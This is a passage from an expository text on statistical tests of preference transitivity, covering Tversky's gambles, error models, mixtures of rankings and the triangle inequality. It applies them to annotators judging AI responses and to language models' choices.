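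Participant 1 behaved much as Tversky had predicted. This participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. The observed choice proportions of six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

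A violation in the observed proportions is weak evidence by itself. Someone with no preference among the five gambles would show one about 88% of the time, ignoring exact ties, because most of the possible sets of majorities among five items contain a cycle. Tversky argued that random choices would have produced as many violations in one direction as in the other, whereas all of his participants' violations went in the direction he had predicted. Random choice is therefore an unlikely explanation for the group's results. The shared direction doesn't show which individuals had cyclic probabilities, so he also ran a significance test for each participant and rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight at the 5% level.

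Tversky selected the participants, so these results cannot show how common such cycles are. He reasoned that selection does not matter when testing whether a given person violates the condition, because he had chosen the participants using separate data. That seems right, but the pattern also depended on the exact gambles. He gave 36 other undergraduates the screening test with the original gambles and two variants. Thirteen met the criterion with the original set, six when he increased the gaps between the odds, and eight when he reduced the gaps between the payoffs. Coin flips would have produced between five and six each time, so only the original set gave a result clearly above chance.

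### Why the usual chi-square distribution fails

Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity with a likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood of a set of choice probabilities is how probable the recorded choices would be if those probabilities were correct. The test divides the highest likelihood among all sets of probabilities by the highest among sets that satisfy the condition. The statistic is twice the natural logarithm of this ratio, and a larger value means stronger evidence against the condition.

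To calculate it for a particular ranking, we find each pair where the observed majority contradicts the ranking and move its probability to one half, the nearest value the ranking allows. If p is the observed proportion and n the number of times the annotator judged the pair, this adds

D(p) = 2n [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

to the statistic. D(p) is the same for 0.8 as for 0.2, since both are equally far from one half. With 20 judgments per pair, its values are:

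| Proportion | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(p) | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.83 | 3.29 | 5.23 | 7.71 | 10.82 | 14.72 |

Participant 1's majority choices contradict the ranking abcde on three pairs: d over a (55% of the time), e over a (85%) and e over b (60%). These pairs' contributions to the test statistic add up to 11.82, the value Tversky reported. He compared it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one for each proportion he had moved. The statistic exceeds the 5% critical value of 7.81, so he rejected weak stochastic transitivity for this participant.

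The chi-square distribution is correct when a hypothesis fixes probabilities at exact values. If the hypothesis is P(x,y) = 1/2, an observed proportion on either side of one half counts against it. But weak stochastic transitivity consists of inequalities. If the single requirement is P(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and the true value is exactly one half, about half of all samples will satisfy the requirement and give a statistic of zero. The statistics from the other half will follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the 5% critical value is 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. If the true value is 0.8, the statistic will nearly always be zero.

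If there are two independent requirements and both true probabilities are one half, a quarter of samples violate neither, half violate one, and a quarter violate both. The test statistic then follows a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, called a chi-bar-square distribution, and the critical value is 4.23 instead of 5.99. The weights depend on which true probabilities lie at the edge of what the hypothesis allows, which the researcher does not know in advance. With five gambles, there are also 120 rankings to consider.

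In these simple examples, the ordinary chi-square distribution makes violations harder to detect, so using the correct distribution would strengthen Tversky's case. But he also did not always use the ranking that fit each participant best, as the test requires, and this made violations look more significant. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, write that his conclusion remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

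The choice of ranking can change the statistic substantially. Tversky's statistic for participant 4 was 15.94, the highest of the eight, and his published proportions show that he measured the distance to the ranking edcba. Three majorities contradict that ranking. Only one contradicts the ranking debca, the 70% of choices that favoured c over d, and using this ranking gives a statistic of 3.29. For participant 1, the best ranking is bcdea, which lowers the statistic from 11.82 to 9.33. That is still the highest of the eight when each participant's best ranking is used.

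Some researchers avoid these difficulties by testing each pair separately, for example by checking whether an annotator chose A over B significantly more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that running several tests produces more false positives than running one, and adjusting for this makes real violations much harder to find as the number of items grows. They also criticise studies that test only one predicted cycle, since five items can form 20 circular triads. A joint test of all pairs avoids both problems.

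### The corrected test and the Bayesian reanalysis

Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, showed how to test conditions of this kind by maximum likelihood, accounting for the shape of the region the inequalities allow. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, when Iverson and Falmagne applied the correct distribution to Tversky's data, only one participant's violation remained significant. With eight participants and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 34%, so one significant result is weak evidence that anyone had cyclic probabilities.

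Iverson and Falmagne's correction of Tversky had little effect on the literature. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the 20 years before their 2011 review, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. They also counted 110 studies published after 1985 that still reported that Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice models generally.

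In 2005 Iverson reanalysed the data with Jay Myung and George Karabatsos, using Bayesian model selection. This method compares models by how probable each makes the observed choices, averaged over all the choice probabilities the model allows. This time, the model representing Tversky's conclusions did best of those they compared.

A simpler case shows how the two approaches can disagree. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 12 times out of 20 each. Moving one of the three choice probabilities from 0.6 to 0.5 is enough to remove the cycle, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 0.81. This is below the critical value of 2.71 for three items, so the test does not reject weak stochastic transitivity. A Bayesian analysis might start by treating all values of the three probabilities as equally plausible, which gives a cycle a 25% chance. The 60 choices raise that chance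 to about 54%, multiplying the odds of a cycle by about 3.5. The likelihood-ratio test rejects transitivity only when the evidence against it is strong, whereas the Bayesian analysis shows which hypothesis the evidence favours, even if only slightly.

Regenwetter and colleagues do not accept that the Bayesian result restores Tversky's conclusion. The candidate models did not include a mixture of rankings, so the analysis could not show that cyclic preferences explain the choices better than changing preferences do. This objection is stronger than the statistical one because it would hold even if every participant's violation were certain.

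### Testing for transitivity instead of against it

If a test does not reject weak stochastic transitivity, the annotator may satisfy it or may have made too few choices to reveal a violation. For example, the majorities of Tversky's participant 8 all fit the ranking abced, so the statistic against weak stochastic transitivity is zero. But the participant chose c over d only 12 times out of 20, e over d also 12 times, and c over e 16 times. If the true probability of choosing c over d were slightly below one half, these three gambles would form a cycle, and choosing c over d 12 times out of 20 would not be surprising.

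Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the usual test by making the failure of weak stochastic transitivity the null hypothesis, so that rejecting it is positive evidence that the condition holds. The statistic measures how far the observed proportions are from the nearest cycle.

For three items, the test uses the observed proportions of choices for A over B, B over C, and C over A. These form a cycle in one direction if all three are above one half, and in the other direction if all three are below. The statistic T is the smaller of two totals, the sum of D(p) over the proportions below one half and the sum over those above. With more items, T is the smallest value for any set of three, because a cycle in any one set violates the condition.

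Suppose an annotator judges each pair 20 times, and chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 90%. The proportions around the circle are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, since she chose C over A 10% of the time. The one proportion below one half contributes 14.7, and the two above it contribute 7.7 each, or 15.4 together. The statistic is the smaller total, 14.7. Toyoda's 5% critical value is about 4.23, so we can reject the hypothesis that her probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity. We can also reject it at the 1% level, where the critical value is about 7.29.

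The critical value of 4.23 is the same as for two inequalities. A violation is hardest to detect in an annotator who has no preference between A and B or between B and C but always chooses C over A. The test mistakes her for transitive only if the error in her proportions for the two balanced pairs is large enough. Toyoda proved that adding items never makes the worst case worse, so the same critical value works for any number of items.

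It is a large-sample value, however, and Toyoda's simulations use between 100 and 900 judgments per pair. For 20 judgments per pair, a direct calculation for the annotator just described gives a false-positive rate of about 4.8%, so the value seems reasonable here too. A larger problem is that 20 judgments are often too few to either reject or confirm weak stochastic transitivity, as with Participant 8, whose statistic is only 0.81. An annotator with observed proportions of 0.7 for A over B, B over C and A over C would need about 26 judgments per pair to pass, and one with proportions of 0.6 would need about 106.

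An annotator can still pass a transitivity test when she is nearly tied between two items, depending on which two they are. If she is undecided between A and B but strongly prefers both to C, a small change in her probabilities cannot create a cycle. But if she strongly prefers A to B and B to C and is undecided between A and C, any preference for C over A would create one, and her judgments are unlikely to confirm transitivity however many she makes.

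Toyoda ran 2,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 3, 10 or 15 items. When the true probabilities violated transitivity in the way that is hardest to detect, the test wrongly confirmed transitivity in close to 5% of simulations. When the favourite in every pair had a 0.6 probability of being chosen and three of the items formed a cycle, the test never confirmed transitivity. Toyoda also simulated transitive annotators, who chose the higher-ranked item with a probability of 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. The test confirmed their transitivity more often when there were more judgments or stronger preferences.

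The simulations included an earlier test by Björn Haddenhorst and colleagues, which assumes that no pair is close to a tie. It was generally better at confirming transitivity at probabilities of 0.55, but at 0.65 Toyoda's test reached high power with fewer judgments, particularly with 15 items. When two pairs were exact ties, the earlier test's false-positive rate rose well above 5% as the number of judgments increased. Toyoda's test therefore seems safer for chatbot answers, since some may be almost equally good.

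Judging each pair 100 times would take 1,000 comparisons for five answers, which is practical for an LLM judge but hardly for a person. Toyoda's test also requires the same number of judgments for every pair, which annotation projects rarely collect. Confirming weak stochastic transitivity does not show that an annotator held one ranking throughout, since someone who regularly switched between the four rankings in the snack example, in the same proportions, would also satisfy the weak condition.

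### Testing whether one score per item is enough

An annotator's choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting a model that gives each item one score. Singh and Davidov (2026) test this stricter requirement in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. Their method is for graded answers, where the annotator reports how much better one item is, not just which one she prefers. They divide her average answers into a part that differences in item scores can explain and a cyclic remainder.

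Suppose the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Without a cyclic part, the annotator would on average rate A above B by 1, B above C by 1, and A above C by 2. A cyclic part of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the first two figures and subtracts it from the third, so all three become 1.5. She still ranks the items ABC, but no set of scores can reproduce these figures. A cyclic part of 3 would change the figures to 4, 4 and −1, and she would prefer C to A. A cyclic part therefore makes preferences intransitive only when it exceeds the difference in scores that it opposes.

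Counting circular triads is a poor test of whether scores fit. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten judgments per pair and a cyclic component that affected only two sets of three items. A test based on counting circular triads detected the problem in 7.8% of simulations, barely above its 5% false positive rate. A version that used the strength of each preference detected it in 49.6%. Their own test, which adds up the gaps between the observed answers and the best-fitting scores across all pairs, detected it in 81.8%. None of these tests can work unless the annotator has judged all three pairs in some sets of three, because scores can always fit comparisons that don't form a loop.

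They applied their test to nine seasons of National Basketball Association results, and in every season, one score per team failed to fit the results. The teams involved in cycles changed considerably between seasons. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams. Pooling seasons could therefore hide cycles present in each one, and pooling an annotator's judgments from several weeks could also hide cycles.

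In *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, Singh and Davidov (2024) had already shown how to estimate the cyclic part and identify the items involved. Both methods suit annotators who use a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", if the steps on the scale are roughly equal. When annotators record only a winner, Singh and Davidov suggest a similar test based on the Bradley–Terry model. It worked in preliminary experiments, but they do not consider it fully satisfactory and leave a more powerful version as an open problem.

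## The view that cycles are errors around one ranking

The simplest account of the bread annotator's cycle is that she ranks the answers ABC and got one comparison wrong. She may have skimmed answer A and missed its best point, or found A and C so close that she could hardly choose. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, lists ways a recorded choice can differ from a preference. A person may misread the problem, misremember the information, combine it incorrectly, forget what she decided, or press the wrong button. The error rate is the probability that a recorded choice differs from the preference the annotator holds at that moment, so a real change of mind does not count as an error.

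Researchers who explain cycles this way disagree about which choices are likely to be errors. In Thurstone's model, each item has a fixed average value, but how good it seems varies from one viewing to the next, and the annotator picks whichever item seems better at the time. She therefore errs more often when the two items are closer in value. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, note that several later models share this assumption, including Duncan Luce's, which is the same as Bradley–Terry for pairs of items.

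Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, instead give each pair its own error rate, which need not depend on how far apart the items are. Every rate must be below one half, because it would be hard to say that someone prefers A to C if they chose C most of the time.

In both versions, errors occur separately in each comparison. If the annotator formed one mistaken impression of C and used it throughout, her choices would follow the wrong ranking but would not form a cycle.

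### How many cycles errors produce

Suppose the annotator's ranking is ABC and she errs with probability e on every pair, independently. Her choices can form a cycle in two ways:

- She picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Only the last choice is wrong, so the probability is e(1−e)².
- She picks B over A, C over B, and A over C. The first two choices are wrong and the last is right, so the probability is e²(1−e).

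The total is e(1−e)² + e²(1−e) = e(1−e)[(1−e) + e] = e(1−e). The same total holds for any other ranking of the three.

| Error rate | Cycle from one error | Cycle from two errors | All cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 12.8% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 14.7% | 6.3% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 14.4% | 9.6% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

Most errors do not produce a cycle. With an error rate of 0.1, the annotator makes at least one mistake in 27% of triads, but only 9% of triads are circular. In nearly all the other triads with a mistake, she has swapped two neighbours in her ranking, so her choices still look consistent.

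Unequal error rates can produce many more cycles. An annotator who never errs on A and B or on B and C, but flips a coin between A and C, will produce a cycle half the time. Models like Thurstone's cannot produce so many. Rubinstein and Segal (2011) proved in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* that if a person draws a fresh random value for each item at every comparison and picks the higher one, the probability of a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30%.

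### Why a surplus in one direction does not prove cyclic preferences

With an error rate of 0.1, one cycle is nine times as common as its reverse, even though the annotator's preferences are transitive. Researchers have often taken such a surplus as evidence of cyclic preferences. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) reports a well-known example, an experiment testing regret theory. This theory holds that people compare two gambles outcome by outcome and give extra weight to large differences, because these would cause the most regret. For the gambles in the experiment, the theory allows cycles in one direction only.

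Each of the 200 participants made choices within five sets of three gambles. One set contained a 30% chance of £15 (A), a 55% chance of £7 (B) and a 70% chance of £6 (C). Regret theory allows people to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Of the 100 people who saw this set, 23 chose in this cycle and none chose in the reverse cycle. Across all sets, 98 people had cycles only in the predicted direction and 19 had cycles only in the other. Loomes and colleagues assumed that random errors would produce both cycles equally often, and concluded that errors could not explain the results.

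But someone who ranks the gambles CBA needs only one error to produce the predicted cycle and two to produce its reverse. Half of the 100 people made choices that fit CBA, and another 13 gave other rankings one error away from the predicted cycle. Only 14 gave rankings one error away from the reverse. Errors should therefore have produced more predicted cycles than reverse ones. The same was true of all ten sets of gambles in the experiment.

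Equal error rates still cannot explain a split as uneven as 23 to 0. If 23% of triads are circular, the error rate e satisfies e(1−e) = 0.23, so e is about 0.36. At that rate, the most uneven split we would expect is about 15 to 8. Birnbaum and Schmidt show that unequal error rates can explain the split. They fit the results for this set closely, without any cyclic preferences, using error rates of 0.01 for the choice between A and B, 0.09 for B and C, and 0.31 for C and A. Someone who ranks the gambles CBA and errs at these rates would produce the predicted cycle 28% of the time and the reverse cycle less than 0.1% of the time.

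A model with no errors and cyclic preferences in 23% of the participants fits the same results equally well. One round of choices can't distinguish these explanations, so later researchers estimated error rates from repeated answers within a session.

Sopher and Gigliotti ran two new experiments to test whether cycles came from error or from cyclic preferences. From the first, they estimated the error rates and the share of people with each pattern of preferences. A model that allowed cyclic preferences did no better than one that allowed only rankings. Their analysis of the second experiment gave a similar result, and they concluded that the cycles came from random error.

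Tversky's case for intransitive preferences is also weaker because errors around a shared ranking could have produced violations in the same direction for all his participants. Iverson and Falmagne's reanalysis, which left only one significant violation, supports the error view too.

However, errors do produce both cycles equally often in the Bradley–Terry model, because the log odds sum to zero around any loop. For the bread answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, each cycle has a probability of about 6.4%. In Thurstone's model, if every item's value varies by the same amount, the cycle that needs two errors is more common than the cycle that needs one, because a mistake between the best and worst items is so unlikely. A large surplus of the one-error cycle is therefore strong evidence against these models, even though it is compatible with a single ranking. Errors can explain the results of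 Loomes and colleagues only if some pairs have high error rates for reasons other than closeness in value.

### What repeated judgments of AI responses imply

If an annotator errs at rate e and her preference stays the same, her answers to the same question on two occasions differ with probability 2e(1−e), because they differ only when exactly one is wrong. In Birnbaum's example, an error rate of 0.1 produces 82% agreement. The expected share of circular triads is e(1−e), half the rate of disagreement, so a cycle rate can be projected from a study that repeated questions but collected no triads.

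*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is such a study, since its participants saw only two responses to each query. Ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and 68% of their judgments matched the first session. If every disagreement came from error, the error rate would be 0.2 and about 16% of triads would be circular. The same calculation gives an error rate of 0.15 and a cycle rate of 13% for pairs where the participant had first called one response much better, and 0.29 and 21% for pairs where the participant had first called one slightly better.

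These projections are rough. Even if the 75 judgments were independent, the overall cycle rate could be between about 11% and 21% from sampling error alone. The calculation also assumes that nobody changed their mind in three days. If anyone did, the error rate was lower.

Another problem is that participants could answer "about the same", and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does not explain how it counted people who gave that answer only when a question was repeated. In the main part of the study, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of repeat answers were ties and counted as disagreements, they would make up more than half of the 24 apparent reversals. Excluding them would lower the projected cycle rate to between 8% and 9%.

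The projection also depends on errors being equally likely on every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, an annotator judging the answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would repeat her choices 67% of the time, almost the same as in the study, but 13% of her triads would be circular instead of the projected 16%. This is because she makes fewer errors when comparing the best and worst answers, and those errors are the most likely to create a cycle.

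Even 8% would be more than the 5% that Tyumeneva and Vergeles found among students comparing their reasons for studying. The difference may come from the task, but people are also more likely to be consistent when they answer related questions in one sitting than when they return after three days.

### How large the errors have to be

The main objection to the error view is that it sometimes requires implausibly high error rates. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that some of Sopher and Gigliotti's estimated error rates exceeded 25%. They accept that error is a reasonable explanation when someone chooses very consistently, but find it unsatisfying when error rates approach 50%. People often choose one option over another close to half the time. If all that variation counts as error, a researcher can attribute almost any set of choices to a ranking that the person frequently fails to follow.

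Defenders of the view can reply that a high error rate need not mean carelessness. An annotator who barely prefers A to C will choose C almost half the time, and the mistake matters little. In the repeat judgments of AI responses, people repeated their choice more often when they had first rated one response "much better" than when they had rated it "slightly better". This fits the reply, but with only 46 and 29 comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. The reply is most convincing when all three items are close in value, as three competent answers about bread might be.

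This explanation does not work for the gambles where 23 people produced the predicted cycle. With the error rates that fit those results, someone who ranks C first, B second and A third chooses C over B 91% of the time and B over A 99% of the time. If she clearly prefers C to B and B to A, she cannot be nearly indifferent between C and A. Under Bradley–Terry, those two figures imply that she mistakenly chooses A over C about 0.1% of the time, but fitting the results requires an error rate of 31%.

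Some pairs may be hard to compare for other reasons. Birnbaum describes a person who is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. She would always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but she might still choose Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half the time, so closeness in value doesn't determine how consistently people choose. But this example has one easy comparison and two hard ones. The gambles would need two easy comparisons and one hard one, which is more difficult to explain without supposing that she weighs C against A differently from the other pairs, and supposing that comes close to conceding that her preferences are cyclic.

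Direct estimates of error rates give the view mixed support. Birnbaum and Schmidt reused two other sets of gambles from the 1991 experiment, with the prizes in dollars. They used repeated choices to estimate error rates, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.16. If no error rate exceeds 0.16, at most 16% of people with transitive preferences should produce the predicted cycle. In 1991, 28% produced it for one of these sets. In the new experiments, only 6–8% did in each round of choices, which errors of this size can easily explain.

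Error is a much less plausible explanation when many people repeat the same cycle. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) examines an experiment in which 100 people chose twice within each of 11 sets of three gambles. For one set, 26 people produced the same cycle both times, even though they had ranked the three gambles between the two rounds. If error rates are no higher than one half, at most 25% of transitive people would be expected to do this. Even 25% would require everyone to hold a ranking one error away from the cycle, err half the time on the pair that creates it, and never err on the others. After allowing for errors, Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets, and weaker evidence or none in the other eight.

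## The view that a person switches between several rankings

A person can also produce a cycle without making any errors. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). After 30 offers of each pair, she has chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A 20 times each. Jim doubts her rationality and considers moving to the adviser of another student, Bob. Offered the same pairs, Bob's adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, which looks like a steady ranking of A over B over C.

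Jim's adviser explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, and the places rank ABC from nearest to farthest. On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and they rank BCA. On Fridays she teaches across the street from the coffee shop, and they rank CAB. She has a transitive ranking every day and never makes a mistake. Her totals form a cycle for the same reason as the votes in Condorcet's paradox, with days in place of voters. The totals for Bob's adviser look more sensible, but he or she cannot be choosing by distance.

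### The triangle inequality

Suppose Bob's adviser is closer to A than to B on 90% of days, and closer to B than to C on 90% of days. Each statement is false on 10% of days, so both are true on at least 80%. On those days he is also closer to A than to C, so he should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, but he did so only 70% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to any mixture of rankings, a model in which one person holds different transitive rankings at different moments, each with some probability. The choice probability P(x,y) is the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. With three items, for example,

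P(A,B) = p(ABC) + p(ACB) + p(CAB),

where p(ABC) is the probability that the person holds the ranking ABC when she makes the choice. As with Bob's adviser, P(x,z) must be at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1. Rearranging this gives the triangle inequality:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

Under forced choice, P(x,z) = 1 − P(z,x), so an equivalent condition is that the three probabilities around a cycle sum to at most 2. The limit is 2 because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. The table applies this condition to the two advisers and three other people.

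| Person | P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(C,A) | Sum | Fits a mixture of rankings? | Weak stochastic transitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Bob's adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 | No | Yes |
| Ranking ABC, 10% errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclic preferences, 10% errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | No | No |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

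If all three probabilities around a cycle are equal, a mixture of rankings can raise them to two thirds at most. Jim's adviser is exactly at this limit. If an annotator chose A over B, B over C, and C over A 75% of the time each, switching between rankings without error could not produce those choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues see no reason to doubt Bob's rationality. But Bob might instead rank the places ABC every day and misjudge the distances to A and C 30% of the time. The mixture model does not allow for such errors, since it assumes that every choice accurately reflects the ranking held at that moment. A violation of the triangle inequality therefore rules out a pure mixture of rankings but does not prove that anyone's preferences are cyclic.

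### What a good fit means

Five items form ten sets of three, and each set gives two triangle inequalities, one for each direction around it, for a total of 20. Some mixture of the 120 possible rankings reproduces an annotator's choice probabilities exactly if and only if those probabilities satisfy all 20. The triangle inequalities are also necessary and sufficient for fewer items. With six or more, the probabilities must meet further conditions, and listing them all soon becomes impractical.

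If we drew the ten choice probabilities for five items at random, only about 5% of draws would satisfy all the inequalities, compared with about 12% for weak stochastic transitivity. With three items, two thirds of draws would satisfy them.

A good fit doesn't show which rankings the person holds. Someone who switches evenly between ABC and CBA chooses each item in a pair with probability one half, and so does someone who switches evenly among all six rankings of A, B and C.

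A good fit does not count against the error view either. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) cites a theorem that Block and Marschak proved in 1960 about random utility models, in which each item's value varies from moment to moment and the person picks whichever is higher. If the values can vary in any way that never produces an exact tie, these models allow the same choice probabilities as mixtures of rankings. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases, so an annotator who follows a single set of Bradley–Terry scores satisfies every triangle inequality, and a test of the inequalities cannot distinguish her from someone who really changes her mind. The test can only detect choices that neither explanation allows, such as a strong and stable cycle.

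### Tests on people

Like the tests of weak stochastic transitivity, this model's test uses one person's repeated judgments of each pair. If the observed proportions satisfy every inequality, the model fits perfectly and no significance test is needed. Otherwise, Regenwetter and colleagues find the closest probabilities that a mixture allows and calculate a likelihood-ratio statistic. They compare it with a chi-bar-square distribution whose weights depend on the shape of the allowed region near those probabilities. The calculation assumes that people draw a new ranking for every choice, which Birnbaum disputes.

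They applied the test to the eight participants in Tversky's experiment, who had judged each pair of five gambles 20 times. Two participants satisfied all 20 inequalities. The other six violated between one and seven, but only participant 3's violations were statistically significant (p = 0.01).

Participant 1's choices closely matched Tversky's predicted cycle, but they are also compatible with a mixture of rankings. A ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices in a cycle through all five gambles, so someone switching between rankings would make, on average, at most 80 of 100 choices that follow the cycle. Participant 1 made 82, but the test gives a p-value of 0.34, so the excess could easily be chance.

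Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that the single significant violation may be a false positive, particularly as Tversky had selected these eight people for their apparent intransitivity. That is possible, but the results still give some reason to doubt that all eight held mixtures of rankings. If they had, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.01 would have been at most about 8%, and participant 6 had a p-value of 0.05.

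They then ran an experiment with 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois, without screening them. Each student judged every pair in three sets of five gambles 20 times, making 818 choices including practice rounds and decoys. One set converted Tversky's gambles to 2007 dollars, with prizes from $22.40 to $28.00. Another had larger differences between the prizes, but every gamble had the same expected value, $8.80, which should have made the choices harder. The third offered prizes such as about 40 movie rentals or 15 sandwiches. The software kept repeats of the same pair well apart, and each student played one chosen gamble for real at the end.

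| Gambles | Students who violated any inequality | Students who did so significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, in 2007 dollars | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal expected value | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Non-cash prizes | 6 of 18 | 0 |

On average, 54 tests at the 5% level would produce up to 2.7 false positives, so chance alone could produce two significant violations. However, both came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. If everyone satisfied the model, the chance that any student would have p-values that low in two of the three sets would be about 0.5%. It seems more likely that this student did not fit the model and that the other 17 gave no strong reason to reject it.

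Failing to reject the model is only weak evidence for it if the test rarely detects violations. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the region a mixture allows, and simulated 20 judgments per pair for each. The test correctly rejected the model in 76.6% of cases, and none of the simulated data sets satisfied all the inequalities by chance. The students' choices satisfied them all in 24 of the 36 tests with cash gambles, so their good fit was probably not due to chance.

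But 76.6% is an average over violations of all sizes, many of them extreme. If someone follows a cycle among three items 75% of the time on each pair, her probabilities add up to 2.25, clearly above the limit. With 20 judgments per pair, a test of that inequality would still detect the violation less than half the time, so the experiment is better evidence against strong cycles than against moderate ones.

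Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve violated the inequalities, and four of those violations were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The team gives this result little weight because some of the studies let people revise earlier answers or did not separate the pairs with decoys.

A more basic problem is that pooling choices across people can hide individual cycles. In the regret theory experiment where 23 of 100 people chose in the predicted cycle and none in its reverse, the three pooled proportions around that cycle add up to 2.09. This exceeds the limit of 2 by too little to be significant with 100 people, so the pooled test would have missed the cyclic preferences even if all 23 people had held them.

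Among the other studies with many judgments per individual, a study of five people found no significant violations, but a study of gray jays found them in four of 12 birds. False positives alone would produce that many only about 0.2% of the time. The jay result shows that the test can detect violations in real choices, which makes the good fit of most human data more informative.

Forced choice could also distort the results, so Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, followed up with a model whose rankings can include ties. They found that people's choices fit this model too, and concluded that researchers should stop developing theories of intransitive choice.

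### Variable choices pass easily

Someone who flips a coin for every choice comfortably satisfies all the triangle inequalities, because her probabilities around any set of three items add up to 1.5. This is a serious limitation, as some of the students' choices resemble coin flips. Regenwetter and colleagues counted circular triads in each student's 20 rounds of choices. For the gambles with equal expected value, participant 13 had 49 out of a possible 100, and coin flips would produce 50 on average. These choices satisfied every inequality, but they might have come from a person who switched between many rankings or from one who had no preference among the gambles and chose at random.

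A study of brain damage has the same limitation. Earlier researchers had found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region involved in judging value, made more cyclic choices than healthy people. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested whether these people's preferences were cyclic or merely unstable. They compared 13 people with this damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Participants chose between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. Each category had five items, and each participant chose between every pair within a category 15 times.

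| Group | Tests of the mixture model | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial frontal damage | 39 | 0 |
| Other frontal damage | 30 | 1 |
| Healthy | 60 | 5 |

The participants also judged each pair once in larger sets of ten or eleven items. In these sets, people with ventromedial damage picked the item they had chosen less often overall in 9.9% of comparisons, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. Yu and colleagues concluded that the damage makes preferences less stable but leaves them transitive.

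The patients' preferences seem clearly unstable, but it is less certain that they are transitive. More variable choices tend to be closer to coin flips, so they satisfy the model more easily. One patient's choice proportions for artworks all lay between 53% and 73% in favour of the item with more wins. No three of those proportions could add up to more than 2 around a cycle, whatever the patient's preferences were. This may partly explain why no patient violated the model while four healthy people did. The results do rule out the strong, stable cycles one would expect if the patients chose by fixed rules with no underlying ranking.

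Five of the six significant violations involved gambles, though only a third of the tests did. Tversky had predicted cycles for gambles, so a few people's choices among gambles may need another explanation, despite the good overall fit.

Researchers can observe the effect of variability directly in language models, because they can read a model's choice probabilities from its output instead of estimating them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 models five sets of gambles like Tversky's, each in six formats. They also varied the temperature, a setting that moves choice probabilities closer to one half when raised. The average model satisfied the triangle inequalities in 25.2 of the 30 combinations of gamble set and format at the lowest temperature, and in 28.1 at the highest. Song and colleagues warn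 that this increase probably reflects choices becoming more like coin flips, not preferences becoming more coherent.

They also gave 12 of the models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new choice. With this record, the average number of combinations that fit the model fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The result often depended heavily on the order of the questions, and one model went from satisfying the inequalities in all 30 combinations to satisfying them in none.

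### Several rankings in one language model

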